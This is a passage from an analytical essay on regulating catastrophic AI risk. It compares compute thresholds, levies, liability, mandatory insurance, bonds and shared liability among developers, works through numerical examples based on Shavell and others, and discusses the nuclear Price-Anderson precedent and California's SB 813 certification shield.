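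Faivre and Cen see revenue as a sensible base for taxes that redistribute the gains from AI. It is a poor base for a tax meant to prevent harm, because a developer can lower its bill by selling less but not by making its model safer. The developer could also lower its bill by moving sales into a separate company, unless the law counted the whole group's revenue. Inflation is slow, so in that respect a fixed revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but a successful AI company can outgrow it within a year or two.

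Counting users has similar strengths and weaknesses. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another Joint Research Centre study, on how to measure the number of people who use a model. A user count suits harms that grow with each user, such as bad medical advice, but it could miss a model that only one person uses to design a weapon.

A levy has to be based on the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and only expert estimates are expressed in that unit. Experts can consider compute, test results, safeguards and the attackers they know about, and they can revise their estimates the day a new result comes out. The AI Act already gives experts a role, since a warning from its scientific panel can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

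Nobody can check the experts' estimates. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every day can soon be checked against how often it rains, but testing an estimate that an AI catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening would take far too long. Whoever chooses the experts can therefore influence the levy without anyone being able to prove it, and Trout's rewards for honest answers would not prevent that.

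Setting a threshold requires less agreement among experts than setting a levy. Experts may agree that one model is more dangerous than another even if their estimates of the probability of harm differ a hundredfold. That agreement is enough for a regulator to decide which model needs supervision, but not to decide how large a levy should be.

### What a 10% error does

Suppose one law imposes safety duties costing $40 million on any model trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and another charges a levy of $4 million for every 10²⁴ operations. The table shows the effect of a 10% error in measuring compute under each law.

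| True compute | Error | Cost of duties | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 × 10²⁵ | 10% too high | $40 million instead of nothing | $41.8 million instead of $38 million |
| 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 10% too low | Nothing instead of $40 million | $37.8 million instead of $42 million |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10% too high | $40 million, as it should be | $220 million instead of $200 million |

Under a threshold, a small measurement error matters only when a model is close to the line, where it can decide whether the developer is covered. Under a levy, any error changes the amount a developer owes. An official whose measurements are rough, but who deals mainly with models far above the threshold, might reasonably prefer the threshold.

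Society also loses less than the developer does. Suppose the duties prevent $4 million of harm for every 10²⁴ operations, so that at 10²⁵ they prevent $40 million, which equals their cost. Exempting the model at 1.05 × 10²⁵ saves $40 million but allows $42 million of harm, a net loss of $2 million. Imposing the duties on the model at 0.95 × 10²⁵ also loses $2 million. If the threshold is in the right place, misjudging models close to it does little damage.

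A small error in a levy costs society little too. In the earlier example, each additional customer for an AI system was worth less than the one before, and a charge of $4 million per thousand customers led a developer to serve 6,000. If that charge equalled the true harm and officials set it 10% too high, the developer would serve 5,600. The 400 customers it would turn away were worth only slightly more than the harm they would have caused, so society would lose only $80,000 of an $18 million net benefit.

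The levy loses this advantage when the developer faces an all-or-nothing choice. In the running example, a system with a true risk of 0.95% should go ahead, but the ban stops it if officials overestimate the risk by 10%. The levy stops it too, because the same error raises the levy to $940.5 million. With the $95 million that the developer expects to lose itself, the total exceeds the $1 billion gain.

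### Staying just below the line

The larger problem with a threshold is that developers know about it in advance and can adjust to stay below it. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid $40 million of duties by stopping at 0.99 × 10²⁵. Under the levy, the same cut would save it $4.4 million. The developer could also justify spending up to $40 million on distillation, restructuring or lawyers to stay below the threshold, and society would gain nothing from that spending.

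Companies also cluster just below the thresholds in other size-based rules. French firms take on extra duties at 50 employees, including setting up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Spain's tax authority monitors companies more closely once their revenue passes €6 million, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, in *Under the Radar* (2018), found that companies cluster just below that figure. Laws that use revenue thresholds could have the same problem, because a company can understate its sales without changing how it operates.

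Nobody has measured such bunching among AI developers, and with only a handful of frontier companies it would be hard to detect. These companies also have a strong reason not to stay below a threshold, since one that capped its training runs at a fixed figure would soon fall behind. Epoch attributes GPT-5's lower compute to competition and to the difficulty of scaling up new post-training methods, so it isn't evidence of bunching.

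Bunching seems more likely among smaller developers and those that adapt other companies' models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that, under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company adapting a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has a reason to keep the modification below 10²⁵ operations. The tolerance for error may also help companies near a threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that compute estimates must be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that used 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations might report just under 10²⁵ and still be within the margin.

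Developers can't avoid a levy by staying just under a threshold, but it encourages them to shift from activities it taxes to ones it doesn't. A levy on training compute would push them towards inference. Faivre and Cen also worry that a tax on all training could lead companies to use off-the-shelf models without post-training that would have improved them. Some of that post-training makes models safer. The state could exempt it, but Erben and colleagues warn against leaving safety training out of the compute total, because it is often hard to distinguish from training that adds capability.

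### Changing the criterion

Every candidate measure becomes outdated, so it matters who can change it and how quickly. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year, with a standing body of experts that can act sooner. They also consider tying it to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. Officials would then not have to keep choosing a number, but a leading developer could raise the threshold for everyone by publicizing an enormous run. Frequent changes could also disrupt training runs, which typically take two to six months, because a run that began below the threshold could finish above it if the threshold changed in the meantime.

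In his footnote, Weitzman also imagined an executive agency setting prices and a legislature setting quantities. The agency could adjust prices more easily, but might also give in more easily to special interests.

In AI law, a threshold could well be easier to change than a tax. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. An EU-wide tax would normally need the agreement of every member state. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

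The Commission does not appear to have used its power by December 2026. The AI Act's first substantive amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed duties for many high-risk systems. However, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned. The threshold was still 10²⁵, more than a year after Erben and colleagues recommended raising it tenfold.

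## Harm too large to pay for or too hard to trace

A court can wait until harm occurs, so it doesn't need compute counts or test scores. But liability works only if someone can prove which developer caused the harm and that developer can pay.

### When worse harm costs nothing more

A developer worth $1 trillion loses everything whether its system does $1 trillion of harm or $50 trillion. It therefore has no financial reason to guard more carefully against the larger accident.

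Shavell doesn't give a figure for how much this matters, but the formulas in his numerical example let us calculate one in four steps.

1. The chance of an accident is *p* = *e*<sup>−*kx*</sup>, where *x* is spending on care and *k* is a constant. One more dollar of care lowers the chance by *k* × *p*.
2. At the first-best level, that dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so *k* × *p* × *h* = 1 and *p* = 1/(*kh*).
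3. Under liability, the developer counts only what it expects to pay. With assets of *y* and a chance *q* of having to pay, that is *q* × min(*h*, *y*), so it stops at *p* = 1/(*k* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)).
4. Dividing the second probability by the first gives *h*/(*q* × min(*h*, *y*)).

The constant *k* cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend on how expensive care is. If a developer with $1 trillion could cause $5 trillion of harm, an accident is five times as likely as it should be. If the developer also has only a 50% chance of having to pay, an accident is ten times as likely as it should be.

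Suppose every $1 billion spent on care cuts the remaining risk by 63%, and an accident is certain without any care.

| Rule | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | $8.5 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion |
| Liability, certain to pay | $6.9 billion | 0.1% | $5 billion |
| Liability, 50% chance of paying | $6.2 billion | 0.2% | $10 billion |

In the last row, the developer saves $2.3 billion on care and causes another $9 billion of expected harm.

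The ratio depends on how well care reduces risk. In Shavell's example, each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If doubling the spending only halved the risk, an accident would be about 2.2 times as likely as it should be rather than five times, and about 3.2 times rather than ten.

### How much developers could pay

In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) offers two past disasters for comparison. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and a company with OpenAI's valuation could in principle pay for that. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, more than 11 times OpenAI's valuation.

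A valuation also overstates what victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value comes from its expected profits, software and staff, and that value could fall quickly after a disaster. If OpenAI's value halved, a $16 trillion loss would be about 23 times what it could pay.

Trout is more reassuring in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion bill, but that many startups could not. His figures for the startups are out of date. They put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, far below the figure in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The leading developers could now probably survive a $20 billion bill.

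Trout chose $20 billion because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. The figure is sensible for judging how much insurance could add, but it is little help in judging a loss hundreds of times larger.

Trout also reviews why a company might behave differently from the simple model. If a company may go bankrupt, each dollar it spends on care effectively costs it less than a dollar, because it might otherwise lose that dollar to its victims. With a 0.1% chance of an accident, however, the discount is only a tenth of a cent per dollar. Owners also lose future profits if their company fails, which gives them another reason to be careful, though a valuation already includes those profits. But a startup that is running out of money may worry more about falling behind its rivals than about a rare accident, and then take even less care than the formula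 predicts.

The prospect of a bailout would weaken the incentive further. If the government rescued a developer it considered essential to the economy or national security, the owners might keep part of the assets they would lose under the formula.

Damages could not be paid after human extinction, because there would be no victims left to compensate and no court to order payment. The developer's staff would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful regardless of the law, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the total loss. Trout calls such a risk commercially uninsurable. He expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two risks are related, and Weil hopes punitive damages would work the same way.

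### Who caused the harm?

The chance *q* covers every way a developer can avoid paying. The victims may not notice the harm, they may be unable to prove its source, or the court may blame someone else. Shavell gives the example of a lung cancer that could have come from the patient's workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes.

Courts could make suits easier to win by requiring less proof of causation, but companies might then have to pay for harm they did not cause. Shavell explains that strict liability would give a polluting firm the wrong incentives if the firm had to pay for every cancer in the area. The firm might close a plant whose benefits exceeded the harm it actually caused.

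Weil's claim that harm from AI is easier to trace than harm from climate change is most convincing when a developer runs the system on its own computers. After the Medicare incident, for example, OpenAI identified the break-in from its own records, although it took 54 days.

Harm is harder to trace when several models contribute to it. Suppose an attacker learns about a pathogen from one company's model and about laboratory equipment from another's. If either model could have answered all the questions, each company can argue that the attack would have happened without it. A court that accepted both arguments would hold neither company liable. If the attacker needed both models, either company could have prevented the whole loss, but splitting the damages equally would give each only half the incentive to do so. Trout adds that current liability law is unlikely to cover many of the harms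 that could arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it would be so hard to identify which agents caused them.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, has no record of what people do with their copies. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model Meta had published. But investigators would first have to recover the terrorists' copy or find other evidence of which model they had used. Meta could also argue that the modification, rather than the original model, made the attack possible.

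When a criminal uses a model to harm people, the victims have a strong reason to sue the developer, since the criminal is unlikely to have much money. The developer can reply that the criminal's decision caused the loss. Under negligence, the victims would also have to show that the developer should have done more to prevent misuse.

Some harm may not appear for years. People breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. Similarly, an AI coding agent could leave a flaw in widely used software that nobody exploits for ten years. By then, the agent's developer might have deleted its records or gone out of business, and the managers who released the agent would probably have left.

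If a developer had only a 50% chance of having to pay for harm it caused, doubling the damages would make up for that. But a developer worth $1 trillion could pay double damages only for harm of up to $500 billion.

The table applies the formula to several cases and gives the probability of an accident as a multiple of the first-best probability. The two chances of paying are assumptions.

| Harm | Developer's assets | 90% chance of paying | 25% chance of paying |
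|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $1.4 trillion | 1.1 | 4 |
| $125 billion | $20 billion | 7 | 25 |
| $16 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 13 | 46 |
| $16 trillion | $20 billion | 889 | 3,200 |

Better records could move a developer from the last column to the one before it, which would cut the chance of an accident by almost three quarters in every row. That nearly solves the problem for the richer developer and the smaller disaster. But liability would still be far too weak for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic, even if victims could always identify the developer.

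Weil's comparison with climate change is fair for accidents involving a system that its developer runs and monitors, but less persuasive for an attack with a downloaded or stolen model, where the loss could be enormous and the evidence poor.

### Insurance and bonds

A law can require a company to have enough money to cover the harm it might cause before it begins a dangerous activity. The company could hold the assets itself, buy liability insurance or post a bond, which is a sum or guarantee that the state can use if the company fails to meet its obligations. This has to be compulsory because a company gains little from insuring against a bill it could never pay.

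Shavell shows how insurance can preserve the incentive to take care. If the insurer can observe the developer's care, it can charge a premium equal to the expected harm. The developer then chooses the first-best level of care, as it would if it could pay for all the harm itself. If the insurer can't observe care, full cover would leave the developer with little reason to be careful, so the insurer will usually offer only partial cover.

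Insurance reduces the excess risk of an accident much more for small developers than for large ones. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets could cause $125 billion of harm and was certain to be held liable. An accident would then be 125 times as likely as it should be. If the developer had to buy $20 billion of insurance on top of its assets, at a price that depended on how careful it was, that multiple would fall to about six. For a company worth $1.4 trillion that could cause $16 trillion of harm, the same insurance would lower the multiple only from 11.4 to 11.3.

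Texas provides evidence of what a bond can do. Oil and gas producers there must plug their old wells, which can otherwise contaminate groundwater, but a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state to do it. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring bonds from producers across the industry. The sums were modest. A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) uses company-level data to compare the industry before and after the change. About 6% of producers left the market almost immediately. They were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater outcomes, improved sharply.

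These results suggest that the chance to escape liability through bankruptcy had subsidized risky small producers. A similar rule for AI could exclude developers that can't afford to cover the risks they create. It might also exclude safe developers with little money, unless insurers could recognize them and charge them less. The evidence is weaker for the largest risks, because engineers know roughly what it costs to plug a well, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe.

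### What insurers offer for AI

Ordinary business insurance policies already cover some harm from AI, often without mentioning AI. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most losses so far, such as those from false information or copyright violations. Insurers call this unpriced exposure "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in the 2010s.

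Insurers have begun to exclude such losses. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Meanwhile, specialist cover is growing. Sellers include startups such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Trout's employer), and established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb.

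As of December 2025, these insurance products covered only small and medium-sized accidents, mainly those that harm a developer's customers. Existing policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payout for a single claim. The market was therefore growing for harms that companies could usually pay for themselves, while excluding disasters too large for them to cover.

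A legal requirement would not by itself make catastrophe cover available. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At 8%, cover of $300 million would cost a developer $24 million a year. Trout expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million of cover.

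### When insurers make their customers safer

Even if cover is available, it may not reduce harm. An insured company has less to lose, so insurance helps only if the insurer more than makes up for this by checking the company's precautions, charging less for safer behaviour or refusing cover.

Trout draws on examples from several industries. American car insurers, for instance, fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. One study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But those drivers were already safer than average when they signed up, so the result may not apply to everyone.

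Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped companies hide damaging information after a breach, which reduced the companies' liability but increased the risk of harm. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court and so makes preventing harm a better investment than legal maneuvering.

He also finds that insurers make more effort when a few customers hold very large policies and when the insurer specializes in one industry. For frequent, minor pollution, some studies find that insurance increases harm or does little to reduce it. The evidence is more favorable for severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from fuel tanks. Mutual insurers have an especially good record, partly because the customers who own them keep the savings from fewer accidents.

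Insurers are less reliable when nobody has foreseen the danger. They had not priced in the losses from the September 2001 attacks or the long business closures during the coronavirus pandemic. After the attacks, terrorism cover became scarce and expensive, and the American government had to intervene. Trout points out that governments had not foreseen these disasters either. He also admits that few studies are strong enough to show how much insurance reduces losses, because careful companies and people may be more likely to buy it.

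Based on these findings, he proposes that only the few developers at the frontier of AI be required to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each policy would have to cover at least $2 billion and could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not buy the policy from an insurer they own, since it would have little reason to challenge its parent.

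Because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such policies, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If developers didn't, the government would require insurers to provide the cover jointly. Trout expects a mutual to charge less and invest more in safety. Developers could also share the cost of research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals.

A $2 billion policy would do little to make the largest developers pay for a catastrophe. Its main benefit would be to involve an outside insurer that loses money if it misjudges the danger and can refuse to cover a developer that won't improve. That benefit depends on the insurer knowing what to ask for and the government being willing to stop a developer that can't get cover.

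### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would go beyond insurance. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He bases the idea on American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

Suppose one of five developers, each worth $1 trillion, causes $5 trillion of harm. The victims would receive at most $1 trillion under ordinary liability. Friedman's plan could in principle compensate them in full, but it would ruin all five developers.

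The developer that caused the harm still loses only $1 trillion, so its incentive to take care is no stronger than before. But the other four now have $4 trillion at stake, and Friedman expects the developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. If they could control each other perfectly, they would reduce the risk to its first-best level. For a $16 trillion catastrophe, an accident would still be 3.2 times as likely as it should be, because the five together could pay only $5 trillion.

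However, monitoring a rival is difficult because developers keep their models and research secret. A company that found a problem at a competitor also could not order it to stop. Cooperation might also break competition law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption. He would let developers form a mutual insurer that charged safer members less, as many large American law firms have done.

The plan could also make developers less careful if their rivals had to pay too soon. In the example, if the others started paying after the first $100 billion, the developer at fault would pay for only a fiftieth of the harm. Friedman thinks the simplest solution is to make that developer use up all its money first. But he worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous company acquire its staff and technology. He considers alternatives, such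 as having the others pay earlier but requiring the developer at fault to repay them over time.

A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, and could include computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Under such a formula, as under a levy on compute or revenue, making the same model safer would not reduce the developer's share.

Friedman's plan also does not cover harm that nobody can trace. The other developers pay only after a court finds one developer liable, and he accepts that the plan would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

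### The nuclear precedent

The United States already has a system of this kind for nuclear power, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers had refused to cover the first power plants, so Congress required operators to buy the insurance that was available and promised government money for larger losses. It later phased out most of that funding, partly because operators might be less careful if they expected public money.

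Under the act, each plant site has had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance since 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country may have to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions come to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would decide whether to provide more.

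The second layer, which Congress added in 1975, is close to what Friedman proposes. It gave each operator a financial stake in the safety of all the others, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that operators set up effective monitoring only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. One reason may be that they pay into this layer only after an accident, so the cost was easy to ignore.

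After the meltdown, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their performance. A mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it can also go to the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's license. In one case, it forced out a plant owner's two top executives by giving the regulator damaging information.

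This suggests that competing companies can monitor each other well, but that shared liability alone may not make them start. Nuclear operators can also share information more easily because they seldom compete for the same customers, whereas AI developers would have to open their systems to companies trying to overtake them.

The price of the insurance depends only partly on risk. The private insurer's nuclear engineers inspect the plants, and their ratings affect the premium for the first layer. In the second layer, the operator that caused the accident owes the same amount per reactor as every other operator.

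The sums are also far too small for the worst AI risks. The $16 billion would cover about an eighth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina and a thousandth of the estimated cost of the COVID-19 pandemic. Five AI developers could raise as much by contributing $3.2 billion each, which the largest could probably afford. But if the law then capped their liability at that total, as Price-Anderson does, OpenAI would not be liable for losses above the cap, even though it could pay for part of them.

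Weil objects to the act for this reason. He thinks it makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, because it gives companies no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. In the nuclear industry, safety rules and the threat of losing a license still give companies a reason to prevent such harm.

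## Using the instruments together

Nuclear operators answer to inspectors, courts and insurers at once. Shavell observes that many, if not most, risky activities are subject to both regulation and liability. His 1983 model shows when it is worth adding one instrument to the other.

### A lower standard with liability behind it

When a regulatory standard and liability apply together, each party must meet the standard and also pay for any harm it causes. It therefore spends on care either the amount the standard requires or the amount liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher.

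When officials rely on a standard alone, lowering it makes everyone less careful. If liability also applies, the more dangerous parties may already be taking more care than the standard requires, so lowering it affects only the safer ones. Officials can then choose a standard that suits the safer parties.

The table again uses Shavell's numerical example, where the best standard without liability is $86.12. The standards are his, and the average costs are calculated from his formulas.

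| Assets and chance of suit | Best standard with liability | Parties it affects | Average cost, better instrument alone | Average cost, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | $70 | Those who would do less than about $13,000 of harm | $94.73 | $94.73 |
| $70,000, 65% | $76 | Those who would do less than about $31,000 of harm | $96.12 | $96.04 |
| $60,000, 50% | $86.12 | Everyone | $96.12 | $96.12 |

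In the second row, the parties that the standard affects would do $20,000 of harm on average, and a party that would do that much harm should spend $76 on care. In the third row, liability alone would lead even the most dangerous party to spend only $80.06, so nobody exceeds the standard and liability adds nothing.

Shavell stresses that joint use is generally an improvement, but in his example it saves only about a tenth of a cent per party in the first row and eight cents in the second. One reason the savings are so small is that all his parties are equally rich. If half had no assets and the other half had $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best joint standard would be about $84.60, and the saving over the standard alone would rise to 24 cents. The standard would restrain the parties without assets, and liability would make the most dangerous of the others do more than it requires.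 AI developers also differ greatly in wealth, so joint use may be worth more for them than Shavell's figures suggest.

The best joint standard also depends on what the regulator knows. In his extended model, only the regulator can see part of the harm, and the parties expect that part to be $10,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best joint standard is $70 if they are right and $81 if the hidden part is $20,000. If there is no hidden harm, the regulator should set no standard, because liability already makes most parties spend more than they need to.

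A regulator can therefore relax a threshold only to the extent that developers expect to pay for the harm. A developer with $1.4 trillion in assets and a 90% chance of having to pay expects to lose at most $1.26 trillion from an accident. If each accident would do about $16 trillion of harm, liability would not make any developer careful enough, and lowering the threshold would make them all less careful. But the regulator could reasonably set light rules for chatbots that give bad financial advice, since their developers could pay for most of the damage.

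### When nobody knows what the court will require

Liability can also be weak because the law is vague. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, study injurers who face negligence suits but don't know exactly how much care a court will demand. They show that a safety rule can correct the resulting mistakes, and that officials should set the rule lower than if they used it alone.

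A rule that requires only a low level of care can have a large effect. In an invented example, an accident would again do $100 million of harm, and the developer is unsure how a court would judge each level of care.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Chance that a court finds negligence | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | 25% | $2.5 million |
| $1 million | 7% | 24% | $2.68 million |
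| $2 million | 4% | 15% | $2.6 million |
| $5 million | 2% | 10% | $5.2 million |

Society would be best off if the developer spent $2 million on safety. Under liability alone it spends nothing, because a small effort would hardly improve its chances in court. If a rule requires it to spend at least $1 million, its cheapest remaining choice is to spend $2 million. Officials only need to rule out the worst choice, because the prospect of a lawsuit then leads the developer to spend the full $2 million.

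A minimum rule helps only when uncertainty makes developers too careless. Some developers may instead spend too much to be sure of satisfying a court, and a clearer legal standard would help them more than another minimum. Courts have decided so few cases on frontier AI that it is hard to say which mistake is more common.

### A levy for the harm that escapes suit

Shavell finds that the state should use liability to its full extent and add a tax only for the harm that injurers would not be sued for. Cutting damages and raising a simple tax to compensate would make the incentive depend less on how much danger each injurer poses.

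The earlier example of two AI systems shows how much combining the instruments can help. One system causes $2 million of expected harm per thousand customers and the other causes $6 million. Ideally, the first would have 8,000 customers and the second 4,000. Suppose victims have a 50% chance of bringing a successful suit.

| Instrument | Customers of the safer system | Customers of the more dangerous system | Average loss per developer |
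|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of $4 million per thousand customers | 6,000 | 6,000 | $2 million |
| Full liability | 9,000 | 7,000 | $2.5 million |
| Full liability and a levy of $2 million | 7,000 | 5,000 | $0.5 million |

Together, the levy and liability remove three quarters of the loss that remains under the better single instrument. The levy reduces the total number of customers, and liability keeps the more dangerous system smaller.

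The levy can't make up for everything that liability misses, because it doesn't reward precautions it doesn't measure. If victims recovered a fifth of their losses on average, the $300 million safeguard in the running example would save the developer $224 million, including $80 million of its own expected losses, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

### A limit with a price on either side

Prices and quantity limits can also be combined without involving the courts. *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed that the state issue a limited number of tradable pollution licences, charge companies for emissions above their licences and pay them for licences they don't use. The charge limits the cost of compliance if cutting emissions turns out to be expensive, and the payment rewards companies for cutting further when they can do so cheaply.

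A version of the testing example from the discussion of Weitzman's formula shows the advantage. The state requires ten months of testing, and each month turns out to cost $4 million more or less than expected. If the benefit of another month falls by $2 million each month, as fast as the cost rises, a $30 million charge and a fixed requirement do equally well on average.

The state could instead keep ten months as the target, charge $32 million for each missing month and pay $28 million for each extra one. The developer would test for nine months if costs were high and eleven if they were low. In either case society would be $2 million better off than under the fixed requirement.

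For catastrophic risk, however, a limit on the cost of compliance is dangerous. A $20 million surprise in the monthly cost would cut testing to one month, as it did under the plain $32 million charge. A regulator might accept that for a system that could cause ordinary losses, but not for one that could help someone build a biological weapon. A mixed rule for AI would therefore need a minimum amount of testing that no developer could pay to avoid.

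### How the parts could fit together for AI

Proposals for AI already mix the instruments. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover required for models with greater dangerous capabilities. Trout's proposed fee for catastrophic risk is a levy that would apply only above a compute threshold. A legislature could also impose strict liability above a threshold and keep developers below it under ordinary negligence.

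Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets builds a system that might cause an accident costing outsiders $100 billion.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $2 billion |
| $100 million | 1% | $1.1 billion |
| $300 million | 0.4% | $700 million |
| $600 million | 0.2% | $800 million |

The best choice is to spend $300 million on precautions. Suppose that under negligence, victims would have a 40% chance of winning however much the developer spent, because courts find its safeguards hard to judge. The developer then expects an accident to cost it $8 billion, which is too little to make any precaution worthwhile.

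Now suppose the system fails a test for dangerous capabilities, which triggers further rules. Strict liability and a duty to keep good records raise the victims' chance to 90%. The developer must also buy $40 billion of insurance, at a premium that reflects how careful it is, and pay a levy on the expected harm that neither its assets nor the insurance would cover. The next table adds these rules one at a time.

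| Rules in force | Expected payment after an accident | Spending on care | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $8 billion | $0 | $160 million |
| Strict liability and records | $18 billion | $100 million | $280 million |
| The same, with insurance | $54 billion | $300 million | $516 million |
| The same, with insurance and the levy | $54 billion | $300 million | $700 million |

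Liability and insurance bring care up to the right level. The $184 million levy doesn't change the level of care, but it does affect whether the developer releases the system. If release were worth $650 million but cost society $700 million, the developer would go ahead without the levy and hold the system back with it.

The levy has to exclude the harm that liability already covers. If officials charged for the whole $400 million of expected harm on top of liability, the developer's cost would rise to $916 million. The developer would then hold back systems worth, say, $800 million that it ought to release.

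The insurance is the least realistic part, since commercial insurers would not offer close to $40 billion. With only $2 billion of cover, Trout's proposed minimum, the developer would spend $100 million on care. A larger levy could make up the difference, but only if officials lowered it for developers with better safeguards. To do that, they would need the detailed knowledge that insurers were supposed to supply.

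The threshold exempts developers of safer systems from the cost of these rules, but this developer could cut its expected cost from $700 million to $160 million by staying under it. Weil's rising scale would make each step smaller.

### Should meeting the standard protect a developer?

The instruments conflict when a developer meets every official requirement and its system still causes harm. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, complying with regulation does not make a party immune from suit. Some proposals for AI would change that principle.

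One reason to protect developers from liability is that those who don't know what a jury will demand may delay useful products, and investors may be reluctant to fund them. Protection also rewards voluntary inspection, as in Ball's certification plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) quotes a group of academics and civil society experts who supported such a plan in California. They argued that independent experts could keep standards current as the technology changed, and that legal clarity would help people adopt it.

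The committee's staff replied that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than certification required. Companies that deploy AI might avoid examining it, so that nobody could show they had caused harm on purpose. Certifiers competing for customers would also be tempted to lower their standards.

In Shavell's example, parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and the regulator has set the low joint standard of $70. If meeting that standard protected them from suit, they would all spend exactly $70 on care, and the average total cost would rise from $94.73 to about $120. Raising the standard to $86.12 would bring the cost down to $96.12. A legislature that protects compliant parties from suit therefore needs a much stricter standard than one that leaves liability in place.

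With $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, a shield from liability would do no harm in the model, because liability wasn't making anyone more careful. This suggests that a shield does the least harm for catastrophes whose damages far exceed what a developer could pay, if the threshold is already as strict as it should be. But the model leaves out other effects of liability. A shield would remove the incentive to discover precautions that no regulator has thought of, and would leave victims uncompensated. If it also covered smaller accidents, it would block Weil's method of charging developers for the risk of catastrophe that those accidents reveal.

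The law can also give compliance some weight without making it decisive. A court could presume that a certified developer took due care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary, or it could consider the certification alongside other evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California told the committee that courts can already weigh certification in this second way. A developer can argue that it followed a good standard, and the victim can respond that the standard was inadequate.

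### How California's shield disappeared

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defence to any claim except one of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

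The defence covered both the developer of a certified system and the companies that used it. The committee's staff imagined a company that noticed serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars and put them on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

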